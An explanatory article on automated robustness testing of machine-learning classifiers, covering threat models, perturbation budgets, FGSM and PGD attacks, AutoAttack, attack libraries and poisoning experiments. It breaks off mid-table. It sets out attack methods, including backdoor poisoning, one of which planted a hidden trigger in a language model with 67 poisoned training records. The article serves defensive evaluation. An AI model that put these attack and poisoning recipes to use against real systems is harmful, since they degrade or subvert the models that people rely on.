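# Automated Tests of Machine Learning Models Against Adversarial Inputs and Poisoned Training Data

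## What these tests measure

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine learning systems learn from data. An attacker may alter an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, or may tamper with the examples a model learns from. An assessment script is a program that carries out such attacks under fixed settings, against a model or its training procedure, and measures how often they succeed. A developer might run one before releasing a model, and a buyer might ask to see the result.

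### Classifiers, scores and gradients

Most of these tests target a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The model receives the input as numbers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. For each class the model computes a raw score, or logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the paper on a Python library of attacks and defences, gives the probability of class i for input x as F_i(x) = exp(Z_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(Z_j(x)), where Z_i(x) is the logit for class i. With only two classes, logits of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The model's answer is the class with the highest score, in this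 case "cat".

The model gets its behaviour from training data, usually a large set of examples, each labelled with its correct class. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower a loss, a single number that grows as the model gives the correct class less probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log F_y(x), where y is the correct label. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the picture shows a cat and 1.31 if it shows a dog.

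For each number that could change, a gradient gives the rate at which the loss (a measure of the model's error) would rise or fall if that number increased slightly. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the input, and change every pixel in the direction that increases the loss.

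### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training data

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of these attacks as AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates predictive systems such as classifiers from generative ones such as chatbots, then sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make a predictive system unusable, make it give wrong answers that serve the attacker, or extract private information from it. Tests of evasion and poisoning do not cover privacy attacks, which require different measurements.

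In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do. The change can be simple. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

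A poisoning attack happens during training and damages the resulting model. Some attacks aim to degrade the model's performance in general, which NIST classifies under "availability". The crudest method is label flipping, where the attacker attaches wrong labels to some of the training examples. Targeted poisoning aims to cause errors on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour largely unchanged. Backdoor poisoning plants a hidden behaviour that the model shows only in the presence of a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. The attacker has to plant the trigger in the training data and present it again later, and Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires control of both training and test data. They also count model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the weights directly and which a script that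 only tampers with data will not cover.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) describe a small experiment in which checking ordinary accuracy might have revealed degradation but could not have revealed a backdoor. They trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, and it labelled 90.05% of the test images correctly. Wrong labels on 5% of the training images lowered that to 87.65%. In a separate run, they stamped a 3-by-3-pixel white square on 5% of the training images and relabelled those images as zeros. Accuracy was 90.10%, slightly higher than the clean model's, but when the square appeared on test images of other digits, the model classified 98.56% of them as zero.

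### Saying who the attacker is

The success rate of each of these attacks depends on what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A statement of those things is called a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, argues that without a threat model a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits can replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog. The attacker's goal determines which errors count. Someone testing a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and not about harmless programs that are flagged as malicious.

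Tests differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. With white-box access, the attacker sees everything about the model, including its weights, while with black-box access the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Some attackers fall in between, such as those who know the architecture but not the weights. Black-box access is closer to what most outsiders have, but testers usually prefer white-box access because it comes nearer to the worst case. Carlini and colleagues hold that robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse. This is true of the best possible white-box attacker, but some white-box attacks in libraries fail on models that a black-box attack can fool.

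Tests usually limit an evasion attacker with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change to an input that the test allows. They usually measure the size of the change with an ℓp norm. For example, an attack might change a two-pixel image by moving the pixels' brightness from 0.50 each to 0.53 and 0.46, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of this change |
|---|---|---|
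| ℓ0 | how many values changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 0.04 |

The most common budget for CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is an ℓ∞ of 8/255 (about 0.031), according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Each colour value may change by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The two-pixel change above would exceed this limit but fall within an ℓ2 budget of 0.05, so ε needs to be reported with its norm.

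These norms are convenient, but Carlini and colleagues concede that they match real threats poorly and that a model which withstands small ℓp changes may still fall to a more realistic attacker. They add that a model which fails even this test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters as long as the altered program still does its damage.

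### Accuracy and attack success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under every attack in the test. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. Attack A makes it mislabel 300 of the 900, and attack B also makes it mislabel 300, with 150 in common. Either attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 60%. Together they make the model mislabel 450 images, so the reported robust accuracy should be 45%.

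A model can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues studied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at the budget of 8/255. Other models in their comparison, most of them from research on making networks robust, had robust accuracies of 43.21%, 60.04% and 71.07%.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of eligible inputs, on which the attacker achieves their goal. The figure depends on the denominator. In the invented example, the attacks succeeded on 450 images, which is 50% of the images that the model first got right and 45% of all the images. Counting every wrong answer after the attack, including the 100 that were wrong to begin with, gives 55%. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) counts ASR only over inputs that the model first classified correctly, and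 cautions that the resulting robustness figure has a different denominator from the accuracy figure beside it. For backdoors, Khan and Abusaqer put the trigger only on test images whose true class was not the attacker's target, because if the target is zero, labeling an image of a zero correctly is not a successful attack. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results across the field are routinely incomparable because papers rest on different assumptions and methods, and differences in denominators are an easy part of that problem to fix.

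### The skeleton of a script

Scripts for evasion differ a great deal in their attacks and very little in their outline: load the model, measure clean performance, attack under a fixed budget, score, report. In rough pseudocode, with an ℓ∞ budget:

```
model = load(weights)                        # load
correct = (model.predict(x) == y)            # clean performance
clean_accuracy = mean(correct)

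survives = correct
for attack in attacks:                       # attack
    x_adv = attack(model, x, y, eps)
    check(max(abs(x_adv - x)) <= eps)
    survives = survives and (model.predict(x_adv) == y)   # score

report(clean_accuracy, mean(survives), eps, attacks)      # report
```

An input counts as robust only if the model was right before any attack and stayed right under each one. The check inside the loop catches attacks that exceed their budget, a bug that would make the model look worse than it is. This sketch does not detect attacks that silently do nothing, which would make the model look excellent regardless of its actual robustness.

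Libraries supply most of the components for these tests. In the toolbox by Nicolae and colleagues, a classifier has a `predict` function, which returns scores for each input, and a `fit` function, which trains the model. Black-box attacks need only `predict`, while white-box attacks that follow gradients also need `loss_gradient`. A poisoning script spends most of its running time in `fit`, which an evasion script never has to call.

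### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model is right on the original and on every variation that the budget permits. There are too many variations to check. Around one CIFAR-10 image, with a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 settings, which makes as many as 17^3072 images, a number with 3,780 digits. Random sampling does not help much. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion tries, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A test script therefore uses attacks to search for errors, and counts an input as robust if none of them finds one.

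This method can go wrong in one direction only. If the model really is right on every permitted variation of an input, no attack can break that input, and the script will count it correctly. If the model is wrong on some variation, the attacks may find it or may miss it. The script's count therefore contains all the truly robust inputs plus any fragile ones that the attacks failed to crack, and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. By the same reasoning, measured ASR is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. (All this concerns the test inputs themselves. Whether a thousand images represent the ones the model will meet in use is an ordinary sampling question, and there the error can go either way.)

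A robust accuracy of 71.07% is an upper bound, since a stronger attack could lower it. No attack can lower a robust accuracy of 0%, so that result is final.

A successful attack shows that a model is vulnerable, provided that the altered input stays within the budget and still deserves its original label. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which studies paraphrases that fool text classifiers, treats each success as unambiguous evidence of vulnerability and recommends that researchers report failures together with the search procedure that produced them. A failed attack shows only that "no adversarial example has been found yet", as *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) puts it.

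*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a claim of 60% robust accuracy already allows for failures on the other 40% of the test set, so one new adversarial example does not refute it. To refute the claim, attacks must succeed on noticeably more than 40%. A certificate, however, is a proof that no attack within a stated limit changes a given prediction, so one counterexample within that limit refutes it.

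### Testing a model and testing a training procedure

An evasion test measures one trained set of weights, and its result may not hold after even routine changes to them. Engineers often store weights at lower precision so that a model can run on a phone, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that the resulting errors can reduce robustness. The test script should therefore attack the version that people will use.

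A poisoning test measures a training procedure rather than a finished model, because the attack happens before the model exists. The tester poisons a copy of the training data, trains a model on it, and compares the result with a clean baseline from the same procedure. Khan and Abusaqer did this for two datasets, three kinds of classifier, two attacks and three poison rates, for a total of 36 poisoned training runs and 6 clean ones. When 20% of the digit images had wrong labels, logistic regression lost 7.05 percentage points of accuracy, while a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, lost 0.75.

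Smaller differences in procedure also matter. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-created published attacks on neural networks and then varied the training. One attack, feature collision, succeeded in 92% of trials under roughly its original settings, but in 51% when training included data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly flipping and cropping training images. Another, convex polytope, dropped from 88% to about 19%. A team therefore learns little about the model it ships if it tests one that was trained differently.

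Training is also partly random, so the same poison can work in one run and fail in the next. *MetaPoison* (2020) used 72 models with different random seeds for each of three poisoning levels. *Witches' Brew* (2020) averages results over a random sample of settings, usually ten, because trying every combination of target and poison would mean training a network from scratch each time. Khan and Abusaqer fixed a single seed, which makes their runs repeatable but doesn't show how much the results would change with another seed.

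Repeated training takes a lot of computing time. *Pick your Poison* (2023) estimates that training ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on the large ImageNet collection takes around 100 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), and that training CLIP, a model that links images with text, takes more than 10,000. Seventy-two runs of the smaller model would take about 7,200 GPU-hours for a single poisoning level. The paper's experiments instead start with models already trained on clean data and continue their training on poisoned data, which takes up to 5 hours for ResNet-18 and 15 for CLIP. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but it tests poisoning only in the last stage of training, and the result may not apply to a large model trained on poisoned data from the start.

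A poisoning test estimates the likely effect of tampered training data on the models a training procedure produces. Even a thorough test does not show whether a model already in service contains a backdoor. Finding out whether anyone tampered with that model requires examining its finished weights.

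## Choosing the threat to test and the software to use

Few teams have time to run every kind of evasion test, poisoning test and scan of finished weights. Which ones are worth running depends on the threat model, so the tester should write that first.

### Describing the attacker

In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) studied a real system in which an online shop uses a model to score product reviews and shows the highest-scoring ones first. Their attacker poses as a buyer and submits reviews.

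The false buyer might want to get a dishonest review near the top of the page or to slow the site down. For the first goal, a script that counted every change in a review's score would overstate the danger, because many of those changes would leave the review far down the list.

The next question is what the attacker can do. The taxonomy from NIST (2025) lists control of the training data, inputs to the finished model, the model's parameters and its source code, as well as the ability to query the model. It also covers whether the attacker can choose the labels on training examples. The false buyer controls some inputs and can query the model by posting reviews. If the shop retrains its model on posted reviews, the false buyer also controls some training data, though probably not its labels. That case calls for a test of clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies examples but someone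 else labels them. Control of the source code seems far-fetched here, though less so if the shop pays a contractor to train its model.

The false buyer sees where a review appears on the page but not its score. However, anyone can read the published reviews, which may resemble the training data closely enough for an attacker to train a substitute model on them, run a gradient-based attack on it, and post the resulting reviews.

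A query budget limits how many times the attacker may query the model. Black-box attacks can need thousands of queries for each input, but a shop might ban an account after 20 suspicious reviews. If a script stops at 20 queries and finds no adversarial input, the attack may just have needed more queries, which someone with 500 accounts could have sent. It is safer to run the attack at several limits and report the success rate at each.

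For poisoning, the equivalent limit is the number of training examples the attacker controls, which can look harmless when expressed as a percentage. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) planted a backdoor in a three-billion-parameter language model while training it to classify the sentiment of short texts. When they poisoned 67 of the 67,349 training records (0.1%), the trigger worked on about 98% of test inputs. A determined person could probably get 67 reviews into a shop's training data. With 6 poisoned records, the trigger worked on 19% of test inputs on average, ranging from 2% to 34% across runs.

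### Ranking the plausible attacks

Shapira and colleagues built FRAME to turn a description like this into a ranked list of attacks. A developer who knows the system answers a questionnaire about one type of attacker. Some answers rate, from 0 to 1, how easily that attacker could do things such as alter training data or see the model's outputs. Others rate how much harm each kind of failure would cause. For each attack in its catalogue, FRAME then computes:

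- likelihood = feasibility × success rate
- risk = 10 × likelihood × impact, up to a maximum of 10

Feasibility starts as the product of the ratings for everything the attack requires, so three requirements rated 0.8 give 0.51. FRAME then takes logarithms and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. As a result, the scores are better for ranking attacks on one system than for comparing systems. The success rate is an average from published experiments, with more weight on those that resemble the system. Impact is supposed to rise with the number and severity of the harms. (The formula in the paper, a product of one minus each severity, would make it fall. One minus that product is presumably what the authors meant.)

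FRAME sets an attack's risk to zero if the attacker completely lacks something the attack requires. It also has special rules for attacks that this rule would miss. For example, if the attacker sees only the model's decisions, attacks that need scores or weights get a risk of zero.

FRAME ranked these five attacks highest for the review system. The last column shows their scores after adversarial retraining, a defence that trains the model on adversarial examples.

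| What the false buyer does | Risk | Risk after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Posts variations of a review and watches where each one lands | 5.984 | 1.795 |
| Attacks a substitute model and posts the results | 5.593 | 1.678 |
| Looks for reviews that slow the system, by timing their appearance | 2.849 | 2.849 |
| Looks for such reviews using a substitute model | 2.737 | 2.737 |
| Copies the model by querying it | 2.682 | 2.682 |

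The order is sensible, and the people who run the system agreed with it, but the exact scores are less reliable. Shapira and colleagues used ChatGPT to extract success rates from academic papers, and when they checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. Three experts gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 across six systems, but they had seen FRAME's answers first. Asking them for their own rankings beforehand would have been a harder test. The experts suggested adding a question about query volume, since monitoring may catch an attacker who sends many queries. That could matter a lot for the top attack in the table, which relies on repeated posting.

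The last column overstates the benefit of the defence. FRAME multiplies the old risk by the attack's success rate after retraining, which is 30% here, but the old risk already includes a success rate. If an attack worked 60% of the time before retraining and 30% after, its risk should halve, but FRAME would cut it by 70%.

A ranking like this helps a tester choose which goals and routes to test. It is less useful for choosing which evasion attack to run. FRAME rules out white-box attacks by the false buyer, but the shop's own tester has the weights and can run them as a worst case. The tester can then report one result for an attacker with full knowledge and another for an outsider with a limited number of queries.

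### Keeping a changed input valid

The tester must also decide which changes to an input the attacker may make. For images, limiting the size of the change with a norm is acceptable. Pixel values are close to continuous, so gradient methods apply directly, and a slightly altered photograph is still a photograph, nearly always of the same thing.

Tabular data needs different limits on what an attack can change. Software often stores a category as a "one-hot" group of numbers, with a one for the category that applies and zeros for the rest. In a record of network traffic, the protocol TCP might be (1, 0, 0) and UDP might be (0, 1, 0). An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 could turn the first into (0.97, 0.03, 0), which doesn't represent any protocol, but it couldn't switch TCP to UDP, because that changes two entries by 1. A small budget therefore allows only meaningless changes to these columns.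 In numerical columns, a count of bytes must be a whole number, and the attacker may have no way to alter a customer's age.

The tester has to write down what may change in an input and what must remain true afterwards, because the size of a change doesn't show whether it preserves the input's meaning or function. In text, deleting "not" from "not worth the money" reverses the meaning, so the model should change its answer, but a paraphrase can replace almost every word without changing the correct label. In malware, one altered byte can stop a program from running, while thousands of extra bytes at the end of the file may not affect what it does. The most direct check for malware is to run the altered program on an isolated machine.

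Silva, Maia and colleagues showed in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (November 2026) how much such rules can affect a result. They used their tool, AURORA, to attack a classifier that detects intrusions in network traffic. The classifier combined many decision trees and used two numerical features (bytes sent and the longest gap between packets) and two categorical ones (protocol and connection state). It classified 99.3% of 1,000 test records correctly.

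Silva and colleagues ran three black-box attacks, HopSkipJump, BoundaryAttack and ZOO, first without restrictions and then with a repair step after each attack finished. The repair step rounded the byte count to a whole number and set the largest entry in each one-hot group to one and the others to zero. They also ran A2PM, an attack that takes the rules for each feature as settings.

AURORA discounts attacks that change a record too much. It measures the distance between the original and altered records, then compares it with a threshold:

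Threshold = 2C + Σ_j |median(X_j)|

C is the number of categorical features, which count double because a valid switch changes two entries. The sum adds the typical size of each numerical feature j after scaling. In this experiment the threshold was just over 4. Attacks within the threshold count in full, those at twice the threshold count for a tenth, and the weight keeps falling from there. Past the threshold, AURORA also adds a penalty to the distance for each invalid category.

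| Attack | Predictions changed | After the discount |
|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| HopSkipJump, repaired | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| BoundaryAttack, repaired | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| HopSkipJump, unrestricted | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| BoundaryAttack, unrestricted | 68.8% | 0.1% |
| ZOO, repaired or unrestricted | 0% | 0% |

Unrestricted HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 in columns that can hold only 0 or 1, although it seemed almost twice as effective as the repaired version.

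AURORA also gives the model a robustness score out of 100. With the unrestricted attacks, the model scored 83 when AURORA averaged over the attacks and 73 when it used the most effective attack for each goal. With A2PM and the repaired attacks, the scores were 65 and 13. AURORA labels 83 "very robust" and 13 "not robust". Silva and colleagues use the first two scores to show how a user could misjudge a model. AURORA was right to discount the invalid attacks, but that left almost nothing to test the model with. The 65 has a milder form of this problem because ZOO's complete failure raised the average, so 13 is the score that should worry the model's owner.

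The test covered only one model and one dataset. The rules check each feature separately, so an altered record could pair a protocol with a connection state that never occurs with it. The threshold also lets an attacker change both categories at once, and the median distance of 4.0 for repaired HopSkipJump suggests that this attack often did. Nobody checked whether such traffic would still carry out the intrusion, and if it would not, the 42.9% figure overstates the danger. On the other hand, repairing records after an attack can undo some of its successes, and an attack that searched only among valid records might find more successes.

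### What the main libraries cover

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) surveys 28 tools as they stood on 21 January 2026. The table gives its counts for six well-known ones.

| Library | Main use | Attacks | Defences | Last commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | evasion, poisoning, model theft and privacy | 74 | 37 | 2025 |
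| Counterfit | running attacks from other libraries | 82 | 0 | 2025 |
| Foolbox | evasion, in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX | 55 | 0 | 2024 |
| CleverHans | evasion | 18 | 1 | 2023 |
| TextAttack | evasion in text | 16 | 0 | 2025 |
| SecML-Torch | evasion, in PyTorch | 5 | 0 | 2025 |

PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX are frameworks, or software for building and training models. A commit is a saved change to a project's code.

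For most teams, ART is the natural place to start. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page lists four threats that ART covers: evasion, poisoning, extraction (copying a model through queries) and inference (learning about its training data). This breadth is unusual, as 89.1% of the attacks supported across the 28 tools are evasion attacks. Someone who needs a poisoning test therefore has far fewer options and may have to write part of it.

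The number of attacks is a poor basis for choosing a library. Counterfit's total includes attacks from the libraries it draws on, and AutoAttack, a standard package for testing image classifiers, has only four. SecML-Torch has few of its own, but PyPI's *SecML-Torch Library* page lists optional plugins that add attacks from Foolbox and Adversarial Library. SecML Malware is a separate tool for malware with 15 attacks, and there are also separate tools for language models.

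Amulet, the library by Waheed and colleagues, measures whether a defence against one risk increases or reduces another. It covers eight risks: evasion, poisoning, model theft, four kinds of privacy attack, and discrimination between groups of people. It has only one or two attacks for most of them, and one evasion attack is not enough for a serious test of evasion. But Waheed and colleagues surveyed 11 other libraries and found none that could measure these interactions between risks.

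One of their experiments tested whether DP-SGD, a training method that protects privacy, also stops backdoors. DP-SGD limits how much any one training example can change the model, then adds noise. At its stricter privacy setting, it reduced the success rate of a backdoor planted with 67 poisoned records from 98.9% to 2.0%. With 673 records the backdoor still worked 50.2% of the time, and with 3,367 it worked 98.6% of the time. The method also lowered accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points. A tester who tried only one number of poisoned records could have judged the defence excellent or useless, depending on the number.

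### Checking that the software still works

Owotogbe and colleagues classified a tool as active if its main code had received at least one commit in the previous 180 days. Of the 28 tools, 5 were active, 22 were inactive, and one had been archived by its owner, which makes it read-only. ART and SecML-Torch were active, but Foolbox, CleverHans, TextAttack and Counterfit were not. Excluding the archived tool, they estimated that the median time from a project's first commit to inactivity was 40.63 months and that only about 30% of projects would still be active after five years. Even CleverHans, which had more GitHub stars than any other tool in the survey, was inactive.

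An inactive tool may still work well. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that their rule cannot distinguish abandoned code from finished code, and an attack that was correct in 2023 is still correct. However, the frameworks it runs on may have changed, which could make it crash or, less noticeably, run without altering its inputs properly. Testers can quickly check for this by running the tool on a model known to be weak. An ordinary image classifier with no defences should lose nearly all its accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. If it doesn't, the tool or its settings are probably at fault.

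Active tools also change. According to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*, that version of ART dropped support for the TensorFlow 1 and MXNet frameworks, along with the attacks that existed only for them. Scripts that use those attacks will need an older version. In June 2026 the latest version was 1.20.1, released on 7 July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. Development continued after that release, but a June 2026 listing by OpenTrain AI dated the last change to 12 December 2025, about 180 days earlier. ART's "active" label from January may therefore no longer have applied by the summer.

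The software can also endanger the person running it. NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a flaw in ART through version 1.20.1. ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine learning jobs on clusters of computers, loads model files in a way that can execute code hidden inside them. Testers often examine models from strangers, so they should load such files on an isolated machine and use a setting that accepts only weights.

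### Recording the run

"Tested with ART" is too little information to repeat a test. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the tool's repository and exact version or commit, the date of the run, the framework and other dependencies, the test configuration and any known limitations. They would also record whether the tool was active, by what rule and on what date. The tester should add the threat model, the random seeds, and a hash of the model and data files, which is a short fingerprint that changes if a file does. An invented record for a traffic classifier might look like this:

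```
attacker:     controls an infected machine; wants its traffic passed as harmless
access:       sees "allow" or "block" only; 10,000 queries per record
may change:   bytes sent (whole number, up to +20%), gaps between packets
must hold:    same protocol; the intrusion still works
model:        compressed version, as shipped; SHA-256 hash 41ab...
data:         1,000 test records, 640 eligible; SHA-256 hash 9f2c...
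tool:         ART 1.20.1; repository address; commit 7d03...
attack:       HopSkipJump, targeted; all settings in attack.yaml
seeds:        0, 1, 2, 3, 4
environment:  Python and package versions in lock file; container hash c58e...
tool status:  inactive on date of run (no commit in 180 days)
limitations:  does not check that packet gaps are possible on a real network
```

The lock file lists the exact version of every package, and the container stores the packages with the script. Keeping a copy of the container matters because packages can disappear or change after the test.

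If the threat model uses NIST's categories, the record should also name the edition. Vassilev and colleagues released a draft successor to the 2025 taxonomy on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which take actions as well as give answers. The draft has a separate index for these attacks.

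## Attacking a classifier's inputs step by step

A tester can work out by hand whether any permitted change to an input makes a very simple classifier wrong. That calculation is far too large for most neural networks, so a script approximates it with attacks.

### An attack worked out by hand

An invented malware detector has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and labels a program malicious if the score is positive and harmless if it is negative. A malicious program with inputs (0.6, 0.5) scores 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the detector labels it correctly. The attacker needs to bring the score below zero and has an ℓ∞ budget of ε, so each input can change by at most ε.

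Lowering x₁ by ε reduces the score by 2ε, and raising x₂ by ε reduces it by another ε. Neither effect depends on the other input, so making both changes gives the lowest score the attacker can reach, 0.7 − 3ε. This score reaches zero at ε = 0.7/3, or about 0.233.

| Budget ε | Best altered input | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 | malicious (the attack fails) |
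| 0.25 | (0.35, 0.75) | 0.7 − 0.75 = −0.05 | harmless (the attack succeeds) |

This attack is the best possible one, so its failure at 0.2 proves that no other attack would succeed at 0.2. But in a neural network, the effect of one input depends on all the others, so a failed attack doesn't rule out a successful one.

The 3 in this calculation is the sum of the two weights, ignoring their signs. The same sum shows why tiny changes can matter so much in images. A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs would have 3,072 weights for each class. If every weight were only 0.01 in size, the sum would be 30.72, and a budget of 8/255 could move the score by 0.96, although each colour value would contribute at most about 0.0003. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that neural networks are vulnerable for much the same reason. Their designers make them behave almost linearly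 because that makes them easier to train.

### One step along the gradient

A network has no short list of weights that shows which way to push each input, but the gradient of the loss gives the same information near the current input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which that paper introduced, takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function replaces each positive number in the gradient with 1 and each negative number with −1, so every input moves by the full ε. The script then clips the result to the valid range, such as 0 to 1 for pixels. The attack requires one forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

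In the malware example, the cross-entropy loss has a gradient of about (−0.66, 0.33). Its signs are (−1, 1), so FGSM lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which is the best attack. An attacker who instead moved the inputs in proportion to the gradient would lower x₁ by 0.25 but raise x₂ by only 0.125, leaving the score at 0.075, still on the "malicious" side.

FGSM worked well on the networks of its time. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that a maxout network, a type of neural network, misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a larger ε generally raises the success rate, but it may also make the change easier to see.

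FGSM is weak because the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point. If the loss rises for the first third of the step and then falls, FGSM goes past the peak and may finish on an input that the model classifies correctly. A tester learns very little when a model resists FGSM, so today the attack is mostly useful as a quick check that a script works.

### Many steps with projection

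Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For an ℓ∞ budget, the update is:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)))

The step size is η, and k counts the steps. The projection P moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. With an ℓ∞ budget, the script clips each value to within ε of its original, then to the valid range. With an ℓ2 budget, it shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε, and the steps follow the gradient's direction instead of its signs.

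Suppose ε is 0.25 and η is 0.1 in the malware example. The first step moves the input from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.6), with a score of 0.4. The second reaches (0.4, 0.7), with a score of 0.1. The third would reach (0.3, 0.8), but this is 0.3 away from the original, so the projection pulls it back to (0.35, 0.75). The score there is −0.05, so the attack has succeeded.

For one image, the whole attack looks roughly like this:

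```
broken = False
for r in range(restarts):
    x_adv = clip(x + random_uniform(-eps, eps), 0, 1)
    for k in range(steps):
        g = model.loss_gradient(x_adv, y)
        x_adv = x_adv + step_size * sign(g)
        x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - eps, x + eps)    # within budget
        x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)                # a valid image
        if model.predict(x_adv) != y:
            broken = True
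```

The script checks the prediction after every step, because an attack can find an error and then wander away from it.

The step size and the number of steps must be chosen together. Ten steps of 0.01 can move an input by at most 0.1. Starting from the original input in the malware example, that leaves a score of 0.4, and the script would report that the detector withstood a budget of 0.25 even though the attack had used less than half of it. From a random start, the attack may have to cross the entire permitted range, so η times the number of steps should be at least 2ε. If the steps are too large, the attack jumps back and forth across the region without settling on a peak.

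Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models, with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. A step size of ε/4 with momentum was usually the most effective. It is a reasonable default, but it was not the best choice for every model, and in a security test a poor choice makes a model look more robust than it is.

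More steps allow a finer search, but computation grows in proportion, so 100 steps take 100 forward and 100 backward passes. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the loss levelled off after a few iterations, often well below what a better attack could reach. A 1,000-step PGD attack may therefore still be weak.

Restarts help when the loss has several peaks, because which peak an attack climbs depends on where it starts. If each random start has a 20% chance of making the model misclassify a certain image, ten starts will succeed at least once 89% of the time. A tester can double the number of restarts, then the number of steps, and check whether robust accuracy falls. If it does, the earlier result was too high, and the new one may be too.

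*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the source of the standard form of PGD, started the attack from 100,000 random points around each example it studied. The results were so consistent that the paper proposed that a model robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that relies on gradients. Croce and Hein's stronger tests lowered the reported robust accuracy of the paper's own CIFAR-10 model only from 47.04% to 44.04%, so the claim held up fairly well there, but it failed for many later models.

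### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein blamed much of the trouble on settings chosen by hand and on the habit of relying on one kind of attack. In response, they built AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings. A tester supplies the model, the data, the norm and ε.

| Part | What it uses | Standard run for each image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | gradients | 100 iterations |
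| APGD with targeted DLR loss | gradients | 100 iterations for each of 9 wrong classes |
| FAB, targeted | gradients | 100 iterations for each of 9 wrong classes |
| Square Attack | scores only | 5,000 queries |

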